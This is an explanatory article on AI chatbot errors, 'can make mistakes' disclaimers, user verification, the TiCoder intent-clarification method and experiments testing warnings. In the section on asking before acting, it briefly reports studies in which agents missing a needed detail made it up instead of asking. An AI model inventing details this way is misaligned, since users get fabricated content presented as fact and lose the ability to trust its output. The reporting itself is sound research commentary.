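# Can users catch AI errors? User verification and the limits of "AI can make mistakes" warnings

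## What the warning says and what checking requires

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. A common kind of error is the hallucination, plausible output with no basis in the model's sources or in fact. The companies provide a disclaimer, a standing notice in the interface or the terms of use that output may be wrong. In many disclaimers, they also ask for user verification, which means checking an output against a source, a test or the user's own intent before relying on it.

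Whether users can catch AI errors is a separate question from who is responsible for the errors they miss. A hospital patient may be the only person in the room able to notice a wrong date of birth on a form, but few people would blame the patient if the mistake went uncorrected.

### The notices

Google's notice on Gemini reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design examples, records it on Gemini's landing page in January 2025, and BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* describes it as a persistent footnote to the user's conversations. A personal blog post, 500yojanas' *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*, reports a shorter notice at the very bottom of the screen, with the same wording as the post's title and no request to double-check.

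Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* gives the wording of ChatGPT's notice as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". An earlier version stated only that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Simon Willison (2023), a programmer, noted that this version appeared on every page of the interface but thought it clearly inadequate, because a chatbot that has invented something will go on to invent details to support it.

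The companies' help pages ask more of users than the warning does. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to treat ChatGPT as a first draft and to verify quotes, data and references to outside documents. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns against using Claude as a "singular source of truth" and asks users to scrutinise high-stakes advice and open the pages that Claude cites. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Anthropic's terms of use, as quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), put the whole risk of use on the user.

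Nobody double-checks everything, so Gemini users, who are told to "double-check it," have to decide for themselves which answers are worth checking. OpenAI's "check important info" gives users a rule for deciding, but the rule is based on what is at stake, and an answer can be important without looking doubtful.

OpenAI does not expect to withdraw the advice soon. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that it would stand until the system is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". That condition is so demanding that a system could be far more reliable than the person checking it and still carry the notice. The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*, which reports the interview, puts the error rate of GPT-5, the model at the time, at about 10%.

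### A useful check, the last check or the only check

A request to double-check can rest on different beliefs about the user. The weakest is that the user catches some errors that would otherwise go through. A stronger belief is that the user is the last check, after which nothing else can stop an error from causing harm. The strongest is that the user is the only check.

Taken literally, the claim that the user is the "only check" is false for the large chatbots. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a safety check on every candidate response before display, followed by a ranking for quality. Organisations that run their own chatbots can also tie answers to a verified knowledge base or have an employee review some outputs before they go out, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026).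 But Google's safety check compares responses with policy guidelines to filter out harmful or offensive material, which is different from checking facts such as dates. Google also concedes in the same document that language models cannot yet fully tell accurate from inaccurate information on their own. The user may therefore be much closer to the only check on whether a particular answer is true than these safeguards suggest.

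The user is the last check on an AI's answer when no one else reviews it before it is used. A man who asks a chatbot for a dose and then swallows the tablets is the last check on that answer, whereas an editor still reviews a reporter's draft. How good a check someone is depends on the kind of error and the means of finding it, not on whether they are the last to look.

### Factual errors and deviations from intent

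Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write her landlord a letter about a broken boiler, with a reference to the relevant law. The letter cites a nonexistent section of a housing act and ends by threatening to withhold the rent. The invented section is a factual error. It is false whatever the tenant wanted, and a housing lawyer who has never met her could quickly find it. The threat is a deviation from intent. Withholding rent may be lawful where she lives, and the threat may be well worded, but she wanted her boiler fixed and her lease renewed, which she had not told the chatbot.

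The companies' advice fits factual errors much better. OpenAI lists wrong dates, fabricated quotes and non-existent sources among its examples of hallucination, and recommends checking against reliable sources. The tenant can't find out that her letter is too aggressive by checking it against a reliable source.

The public seems to know about both kinds of problem. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. Most believed that generative AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong, and most also believed that it at least sometimes fails to follow the instructions in the prompt. But a chatbot can deviate from intent without breaking an instruction, as the tenant's did.

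### What it takes to catch an error

A user can catch an error only if they suspect it, know how to test the suspicion, have time to test it, and can still stop or undo the result.

Users seldom suspect wrong answers because they look like right ones. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways users can still come to doubt an answer. It may seem implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what the user already knows, or the user may know that a category of content, such as citations or figures, is prone to error. A tenant who has heard that chatbots invent legal references has a reason to look up the housing act even though the sentence reads perfectly. A general notice doesn't give her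 that reason, because it applies equally to every line of the letter.

How hard an AI error is to catch depends on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling authority that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can check a quotation against the record, but the only way to find a missing case is to redo the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. Omissions may not always be harder to catch, though. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Perhaps physicians notice gaps because they already know what a reply to a patient should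 contain, or perhaps both kinds of error were simply hard to see.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on its form. Passi and colleagues borrow the example of a maze. If the answer is only that a path through exists, the user must solve the maze to verify it, but if the answer shows the path, the user can follow it in a moment. Showing the path lowers the verification cost, meaning the time, skill and access needed to check the answer.

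For some uses, checking takes more effort than it is worth. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, discusses AI review of video evidence, which once meant a single dashcam recording and now means a dozen streams from different angles. To verify that the system missed nothing, someone would have to watch the hours of footage it was meant to spare them. An organisation also cannot work out from a system's accuracy how much reviewing time to set aside. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

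A user can easily stop a result from taking effect when it is only text on a screen. This is harder with an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or running commands. One risk that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists for such systems is that restoring an earlier state does not undo outside consequences. For example, a user can recover a deleted paragraph but cannot take back an email the agent has already sent to a client.

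Blanchard and colleagues propose a vocabulary for what users do at these points, and say that existing studies often conflate its terms. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources, and an attempt can fail. Reliance is whether the response affects the user's decision. The tenant might doubt the section number and send the letter anyway, which is skepticism without verification. She might search for the section, find a page with the same mistake and feel reassured, which is a failed attempt at verification. Or she might cut the legal paragraph because it sounds pompous, and so not rely on the error even though she never noticed it.

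In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. This figure reflects self-reported attempts to check and doesn't show how many errors those people find. General warnings mainly affect how skeptical users are, and the review by Blanchard and colleagues finds their effects weak and mixed.

### How many errors remain

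Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that users catch. The share of all outputs that are wrong and get past the user is then

*e*(1 − *d*).

With 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, there are 500 errors. If users catch 60%, they stop 300 and 200 remain.

A catch rate of 60% may be generous. At the physicians' rate of a quarter to a third, about 330 to 375 of the 500 errors would remain. Passi and colleagues report an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which people agreed with 61% of incorrect outputs, and with 47% when they also saw background information from outside the model, such as the nationality of a singer whom the model had got wrong. If every refusal to agree counts as a catch, 305 errors would remain without that information and 235 with it. The tasks differ too much for any of these catch rates to serve as a general value of *d*, but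 none is close to 100%.

The rates at which users meet each condition for catching an error multiply together, which limits what a warning can do. In an invented example, users suspect half of the 500 errors, can test 80% of those they suspect, have time for 75% of those tests and can always stop the result. The share of errors caught, *d*, is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%, and 350 errors remain. A warning that raised suspicion from 50% to 60% would lift *d* to 36% and leave 320. Users would suspect 50 more errors but catch only 30 of them, because they would lack the means or the time to test the other 20.

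A high *d* also doesn't prove good judgement, because a user who rejects every answer catches every error. For this reason, Passi and colleagues define appropriate reliance as both accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and ignoring a correct one is under-reliance. The formula also counts a misspelt street name and a wrong dose as one error each.

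### Why better systems can weaken checking

At an error rate of 5%, one check in 20 finds an error, assuming checks never miss one. At 0.1%, one in 1,000 does. If each check takes five minutes, the user spends an average of 100 minutes per error found at the higher rate and about 83 hours at the lower one. Someone who checks conscientiously for a week and finds nothing has good reason to conclude that checking isn't worth the time.

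Staying attentive is also difficult. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

People may also stop checking even when a check would be worthwhile. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one of several causes of overreliance, since a user without this bias may still accept a wrong answer for lack of time or relevant knowledge. An observer can't easily tell these causes apart. Passi and colleagues mention college students who accepted several incorrect suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, without reviewing them properly. This looks like automation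 bias, but the students were beginners and may not have known what to look for.

Checking less can also be reasonable. Passi and colleagues quote a thought experiment by Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person makes a good decision by following the system, even when it turns out to be wrong.

A modest improvement in accuracy can be wiped out if users catch a smaller share of the errors. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% while the catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, 210 errors in 10,000 answers get past the user, up from 200. A large improvement avoids this problem. At an error rate of 0.1%, there are only 10 errors in 10,000 answers, so fewer get through even if nobody checks anything. These comparisons assume that the number of answers stays the same, but people tend to use a better system more. *Flow-by-Flow* gives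 the example of a review agency. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

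## The argument that only the user knows what was meant

If users check less as AI systems improve, a company might hand the checking to someone else, such as a paid reviewer or a second program. An argument found in research on human-AI interaction and on software implies that this can't work completely:

1. A request leaves much of what the user wants unsaid.
2. An output succeeds only if it matches what the user wanted, including the unsaid part.
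3. The evidence about the unsaid part lies with the user.
4. Therefore, no one else's check can replace the user's.

The tenant's letter to her landlord fits this argument well. She had not told the chatbot that she hoped to renew her lease, so a reviewer who saw only her request and the finished letter could not have known that she would object to the threat to withhold rent.

### Who makes the argument

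Research on human-AI interaction mainly supports the claim that requests leave much unsaid. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) uses "gulf of envisioning" to mean the difficulty of turning an intention into a prompt that gets the desired response. Users may not know what the model can do, how to phrase the instruction, or what output to expect and how to evaluate it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that users consistently get unsatisfactory output because they put too little detail in their prompts.

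The fullest version of the argument comes from research on program specification, which studies how to state precisely what a program should do. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both run without errors, and a tester who has only the request can't tell which one is wrong. In software testing, whatever supplies the right answer for comparison is called an oracle. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

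A computer can check a program against a specification, but as Lahiri notes in another paper, no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user intended. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can formally guarantee that a program does what the user wants if the intention exists only in the user's mind and in an imperfect description.

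The user doesn't hold all of the evidence about what was meant. Lahiri himself says that human developers resolve ambiguous requests through conversation and domain knowledge, and domain knowledge doesn't come from the user. Software can also infer some of what a user wants. *LiveAsset* (2026) describes a checker that learns from a user's past corrections and compares new outputs with them. In one example, an agent drafts a review of a hair styler that includes the sentence "I save 10 min." The checker has learned that personal claims in this user's reviews must reflect real experience and has a record that the user never timed the styler, so it flags the sentence.

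Such a checker could become very good at predicting what a user wants, but a prediction is correct only if it matches what the user actually wants. If it conflicts with what the user says, the user normally has the final say. The checker in *LiveAsset* also relies on the same user's earlier corrections, so the user has already done part of the checking.

### How TiCoder asks about intent

TiCoder, a method from Microsoft Research, tries to identify the user's intent through small questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the method, and *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) evaluated it with programmers.

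The user describes a function in ordinary language. A language model then writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test by how evenly it splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger, so an even split scores 1 and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it matches their intent. It removes the programs that conflict with the answer and can then ask about another test.

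Fakhoury and colleagues use the example of a function that should return true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The description doesn't give the number of sequences. Suppose the user wants exactly two, so the function should return true for `aa_bb` but not for `aa_bb_cc`. The model writes three programs. Program A wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, program B accepts more than two sequences, and program C does what the user wants. The table shows which programs each answer would remove, using strings chosen to fit the example.

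| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Removed if the user says yes | Removed if the user says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Hello_world` should count | A | B and C | A |
| `aa_bb_cc` should count | A and B | C | A and B |
| `aa_bb` should count | A, B and C | None | A, B and C |

The tests with `Hello_world` and `aa_bb_cc` both score 1/2, while `aa_bb` scores 0 because all three programs accept it. If TiCoder presents `aa_bb_cc` first, the user answers no and only program C remains. If it presents `Hello_world` first, the user's no removes program A, and `aa_bb_cc` then separates B from C.

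Another user could type the same description but mean any number of sequences. That user would say yes to `aa_bb_cc`, which removes C, and no to `Hello_world`, which removes A. Program B would then be the right one. Without answers from the user, TiCoder would rank program A first because it passes all three tests, even though neither user wants that program.

A colleague or another program could answer the question about `Hello_world`, because anyone who reads the description can see that it is not all lowercase. Only the question about `aa_bb_cc` requires knowing what this user meant.

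### Results with programmers and simulated users

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, nine from academia and six from industry, though Lahiri's 2026 article describes all 15 as professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, with a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, one of them correct, and the participant had to say whether the assistant had offered a correct program and which one it was. The control assistant showed all five programs. A second assistant first asked whether two tests should pass or fail, and a third showed only the tests' inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs. Both then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

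On average, participants judged the programs correctly in 40% of tasks with the control assistant, 84% with the pass-or-fail questions and 64% when they supplied the outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. They also reported less mental effort with both versions of TiCoder, and the tasks did not take significantly longer.

Some of the improvement may have come from having fewer programs to choose from. A random pick is right 20% of the time with five programs and 25% to 33% of the time with the three or four that remained after correct answers.

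The study also can't show that only the user knows what was meant, because participants checked programs against written task descriptions rather than their own wishes. The description for the underscore function stated that there had to be two sequences. The experiment shows that small questions help people compare programs with a known intent, but anyone with the same description could have answered those questions.

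In a separate evaluation on 591 benchmark problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the human with a simulated user that answered from a reference solution. On the larger of the two benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4-32k wrote a correct program at the first attempt for 67% of problems. One pass-or-fail answer raised this to 82%, and five answers raised it to 84%. The answers could not have raised it much further, because they are only used to select among programs the model has written, and GPT-4-32k wrote a correct program for only 87% of problems even with 100 attempts at each.

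The paper reports an average gain across models of about 46 percentage points after five answers from a simulated user, who also corrected wrong outputs, but the 14 results in its table average about 33.5 points. Fakhoury and colleagues describe their benchmark results as an upper bound, because real users sometimes answer wrongly or can't answer. The models are also several generations old.

Lahiri's more recent work places TiCoder within intent formalization, a broader programme of translating informal requests into statements that a computer can check. A test covers one input, such as `aa_bb_cc`, while a more general statement, such as "any accepted string must contain exactly one underscore", covers every input. General statements rule out more mistakes, but a user may find them harder to confirm than a single example. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*,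 Swamy and Lahiri (2026) use small tests to find and repair gaps in specifications that AI agents wrote for the contents of an algorithms textbook. Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern self-contained functions, and that researchers still need efficient ways to decide which statements to show a user.

### Knowing what one wants and noticing a departure from it

People can know exactly what they want and still not notice that a long output does something else. In the control condition of the TiCoder study, participants were right only 40% of the time, even though they had a clear description, five short programs and up to 15 minutes per task, and could run the code. Of the three people who failed the underscore task with the control assistant, one ran none of the programs and the other two wrote tests that did not expose the bug.

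Experts make such mistakes too. Lahiri discusses a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated method found the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them. In the same evaluation, automated measures revealed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed.

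A defender of the intent argument can reply that the automated method still needed examples of correct outputs, and somebody had to decide what counted as correct. The defender can also cite the 84% as evidence that users do better when the system gives them something small to judge. Both replies are reasonable, but users can still get small questions wrong. One task in the study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of the participants who had to supply the output themselves answered 3.

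In TiCoder, one wrong answer like this removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question they are unsure about.

### Errors that other people can find

Factual errors, such as the invented section in the tenant's letter, don't depend on what the user meant. The user is often a poor checker of these errors, since people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

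Software has similar cases. Lahiri reports that in one experiment, language models were given ordinary-language descriptions of functions and wrote conditions that each function's output should satisfy. The conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection drawn from large Java projects. He also describes 3DGen, a system that has produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats. Published standards specify what these programs should accept, so engineers who have never met the user can check the programs against them.

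This objection seems right, and it means the argument applies only to deviations from what the user meant. The user is still needed, because a lawyer could correct every legal reference in the letter and leave the threat in place. The user may also have to decide how much a factual error matters, since correcting the section number is wasted work if the tenant never wanted a legal paragraph.

### Deciding what one wants after seeing a draft

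The argument assumes that users know what they want when they make a request, but often they don't. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study in which people graded the outputs of language models while setting up automatic checks for them. Participants needed to grade outputs to work out their grading criteria, and they changed or refined those criteria as they graded. The paper calls this "criteria drift".

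In these cases, nobody has the missing evidence at the start. The tenant may have no view on how firm her letter should be until she reads a draft that threatens to withhold rent. The threat might alarm her, or she might realise she is angrier than she thought and leave it in.

This gives the user a larger role, because no one else can form her preference for her, but it also makes her approval of a draft weaker evidence than it seems. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports criteria drift among both domain experts and lay users, and raises the question of how much was genuine and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. Some of their earlier concerns faded as they read, possibly because the outputs had narrowed their attention. If the tenant keeps the threat, an observer can't easily tell whether the draft helped her discover that she wanted it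 or led her to want it.

People can also show what they want before they can describe it. *ValiAssist* (2026) is about instructors who check AI-written feedback on students' programs. Demonstrating corrections helped them express what they wanted without first stating abstract criteria. But they still needed to see how the system had turned their demonstrations into rules and how it would apply those rules to other feedback.

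### Asking before acting

A model can also ask the user what they mean before it produces anything. If the chatbot had asked the tenant whether she wanted to stay on good terms with her landlord, she could have told it about the lease, and she would not have had to catch the threat later. Asking matters even more for agents, because some of their actions are hard to undo. The checker in *LiveAsset* examines each output only after the agent's actions have taken effect, so it can correct the reply to the user but may be too late to prevent the action.

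Questions can help a great deal when a request is incomplete. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes research in which most models did poorly on incomplete requirements without interaction. When they could interact, they did almost as well as they did with complete information.

The model has to detect that something is missing, though, and models often don't ask when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises several studies of this problem. In one, ten language models tended to ask too few clarifying questions, and this got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents that lacked a detail they needed tended to make it up instead of asking.

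Asking about everything is not a good solution either, since each question takes the user's time. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 700 incomplete software tasks to find which missing information most affects performance, and also studies what makes a question answerable.

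Even a good answer from the user may not be reflected in the final output. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent ask a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions before a language model wrote a formal specification. The best combination of models solved 65.6% of 189 tasks, 12 more tasks than the same specification-writing model solved without the questions. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and wrote the specifications, it solved fewer tasks than it did without asking. The simulated developer also had access to the correct solution, whereas a human user might have to work out what they wanted.

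Fakhoury and colleagues found something similar when they stated the intent in advance by giving GPT-4-32k all of a benchmark's own tests in the prompt. Its first program was still wrong for about 19% of the problems. Clarifying questions can prevent some deviations from intent, but someone or something still has to check the result.

### The user as a source and as an inspector

When a request is ambiguous and the surrounding evidence doesn't settle it, there is good reason to consult users, because they are usually the only people who can say what they meant, even if they first have to decide. This is a much weaker reason to expect them to find every mistake in a finished output. The tenant can say at once whether she wants to threaten her landlord, but she may overlook a threat in a long letter, and she is unlikely to notice that a cited section of a housing act is invented.

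A company could therefore ask users short questions about what they meant and have someone better equipped check the facts. A "double-check it" notice leaves users to check both the facts and whether the output matches what they meant.

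## Experiments on general warnings and on more specific cues

A notice that AI can make mistakes is useful only if it helps people handle wrong answers better. Researchers can test this by showing the notice to randomly chosen participants and comparing them with the rest. So far, warnings have made no detectable difference in some experiments, but in others people who saw one followed less bad advice.

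### A trial of ChatGPT's own notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's wording of the warning. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short descriptions of patients, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, which argued that the other diagnosis was correct, and they could then switch. One group saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other saw the feedback alone.

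Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the notice made no difference, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval corresponds to a rate of roughly 8% to 32% with it. The data are consistent with the notice halving the influence of the advice, doubling it or having no effect. The title's claim that warnings "fail" is therefore stronger than the result supports.

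The trial also didn't test whether students could catch errors, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses and the advice was never plainly wrong. It measured how far people accept advice that conflicts with their own view. Psychologists call this the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 400, is advised 600 and settles on 450 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25. With only two possible answers, a person moves all the way or not at all, so the average weight is about the same as the share of people who switch. The average was 0.15 in this trial, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

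Kıyak and colleagues suggest that students trusted ChatGPT so little that a notice could hardly lower their trust further. This is plausible, but the trial did not compare ChatGPT with an adviser that students trusted more. The notice may also have had some effect. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with the advice, compared with 51% of those who had not seen it. If the notice had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), and researchers usually require less than 5%.

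### Reminders inside the answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people in the United States questions with right answers. They recruited the participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After answering each question, participants saw advice generated with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could change their answer. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. For one group, all advice ended with a reminder that the model might not know the full context and that they should verify the information.

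Bo and colleagues analysed the cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed helpful advice 66% of the time and unhelpful advice 56% of the time. With the reminder, the rates were 71% and 44%. The paper's measure of appropriate reliance is the first rate divided by the second, so a value of 1 means people follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. The reminder raised this measure from 1.17 to 1.62.

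The reminder was the only one of three interventions to improve this measure significantly, and it did so only on the logic questions. On the jar estimates, people given the reminder moved their estimates less towards the advice overall but didn't become significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

Even the result on the logic questions is fragile. Its p-value was 0.04, and it is one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main table. If no intervention had any effect, about two of the 36 would fall below 0.05 on average. Bo and colleagues followed a preregistered analysis plan, which did not correct for multiple comparisons. The share of correct final answers did not differ significantly between groups.

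Participants also couldn't follow the reminder, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources and had given them no way to ask the model a follow-up question. Any benefit must have come from thinking differently about the advice, although people who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as the control group did.

An earlier trial, with two of the same researchers, let students talk to a working chatbot. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave a tutor based on GPT-4 to students in a university databases course in Canada in spring 2024, and 199 completed the assignment. Students first answered a hard question on their own, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a disclaimer about its limitations and to ask the student to be careful about its accuracy.

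The tutor handled the question badly, and its help lowered students' marks. Students who saw disclaimers lost an average of 0.05 out of a possible 1.0, while the others lost 0.14. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Bo, Kumar and colleagues still credit the disclaimers with improving performance, though they describe the experiment as a pilot. Students who saw disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, with an average of 26 words rather than 22 (p = 0.03). They may have been adding doubts and details, but a longer message doesn't show that a student caught a mistake.

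Across the whole class, students became more confident in their answers as their marks fell. Some also didn't want to do the checking. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes from using the tutor would count against the tutor, not the student.

### The same warning in two experiments

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on a task that people can do well without help. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed a disease. In one version of the task, samples with more dark cells than light ones were positive, and in the other they were negative. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the system.

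In the second of three experiments, about half of the 198 participants first read a warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make erroneous recommendations. On the samples the system got wrong, participants who had read the warning made errors about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who had not. The difference between the groups over the whole task was statistically significant.

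The third experiment used the same warning and recruitment platform, but the warning had almost no effect while the system was on. People made errors on 32% of the misleading samples with the warning and 35% without it. A third group, which read the warning but worked without the system, made errors on only 4% of these samples. Bad advice therefore made people fail at a task they could easily do, and the warning did not prevent it. The two procedures were so similar that chance may explain much of the difference between the experiments.

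Vicente and Matute also report a benefit of the warning after the system was switched off. In the third experiment, users who had read the warning then made errors on 15% of the critical samples, compared with 24% for users who hadn't read it and 6% for people who had never used the system. Only the unwarned users did significantly worse than the people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence for the warning.

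Most participants found out for themselves that the system made mistakes. In the third experiment, 85% of those who had read the warning and 81% of those who hadn't said they had detected errors. Their average estimates of the error rate were 20% and 19.3%, respectively, close to the true rate of 16.7%. They could also check each label with almost no effort, because the cells were on the screen. Yet they followed the wrong label about a third of the time. A general warning couldn't have added much, since these people already knew the system made errors and needed to recognise which of the 60 labels were wrong.

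In the first experiment, one group of students learned that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. Their error rates on the misleading samples while using the system were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the risk of error over accuracy. Their data support telling people about errors, but do not clearly support this choice of wording, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly.

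### Placement, timing, repetition and trust

The warnings differed in their wording, their position and the moment at which people saw them.

| Experiment | Warning | When people saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | ChatGPT's own notice | With the advice | No detectable effect on switching |
| Bo and colleagues | Reminder to verify | At the end of all advice | Better use of advice on logic questions, not on jar estimates |
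| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | Disclaimer written by the tutor | At the end of each reply | Smaller loss of marks, just short of significance |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | General statement about AI errors | Once, before the task | Fewer errors |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | The same statement | Once, before the task | No significant difference while the system was on |

Both warnings inside the answer did somewhat better than the notice shown with ChatGPT's feedback. Their placement might explain this, but so might differences in participants, tasks and measures, and none of these experiments compared the same warning in two positions. A pilot study in *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025) comes closest by making ChatGPT's disclaimer more visually prominent. Participants took longer to respond and did more to regulate their own work, which Schneider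 and Kharlamova interpret as a sign that participants were monitoring their own thinking better.

However, people who spend longer on advice don't always catch more errors. Another intervention that Bo and colleagues tested left out the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the rest of the advice. On the jar estimates, participants spent nearly twice as long on this advice as the control group did on theirs, relative to the time each group spent on the original question, but they didn't become significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

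None of these studies tested timing by showing the same warning before the answer to some people and after it to others. Three of them had people answer the question themselves before they saw any advice, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary chatbot use. As Bo and colleagues point out, answering first may itself make people think more carefully. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question without having tried to answer it also has no first answer to defend. A warning might help such a person more, because they probably rely on the chatbot more, or it might help them less, because they are less engaged with the question.

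The largest difference between these experiments and everyday use is repetition. A regular ChatGPT user sees the same line for months and may stop reading it. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are repeatedly unfounded. A notice shown with every answer is bound to have this problem. If 5% of answers are wrong, 95% of the warnings appear beside correct answers. Bo and colleagues expect static disclaimers to work best for new users and short interactions. They suggest, but didn't test, varying the warning or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

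In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, errors on the misleading samples rose from the first half of the assisted phase to the second, both among people who had read the warning and among those who hadn't. The warning's influence may have faded as people saw one correct label after another. Repeated exposure to the warning can't explain the rise, because people read it only once. In the first experiment, by contrast, the students who heard "20% wrong" stayed about equally cautious throughout.

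Habituation was still an open question in August 2026, when *The Transparency Trap* listed it as a subject for future work. The study asked 52 people, mostly young, highly educated and familiar with technology, to rate their trust in AI answers, how correct the answers seemed and how much the disclaimer influenced them. It presents the results as evidence that disclaimers are ineffective even for a sophisticated audience. But it didn't directly measure whether participants had noticed or read the disclaimer, so it can't distinguish people who dismissed the warning from people who never saw it.

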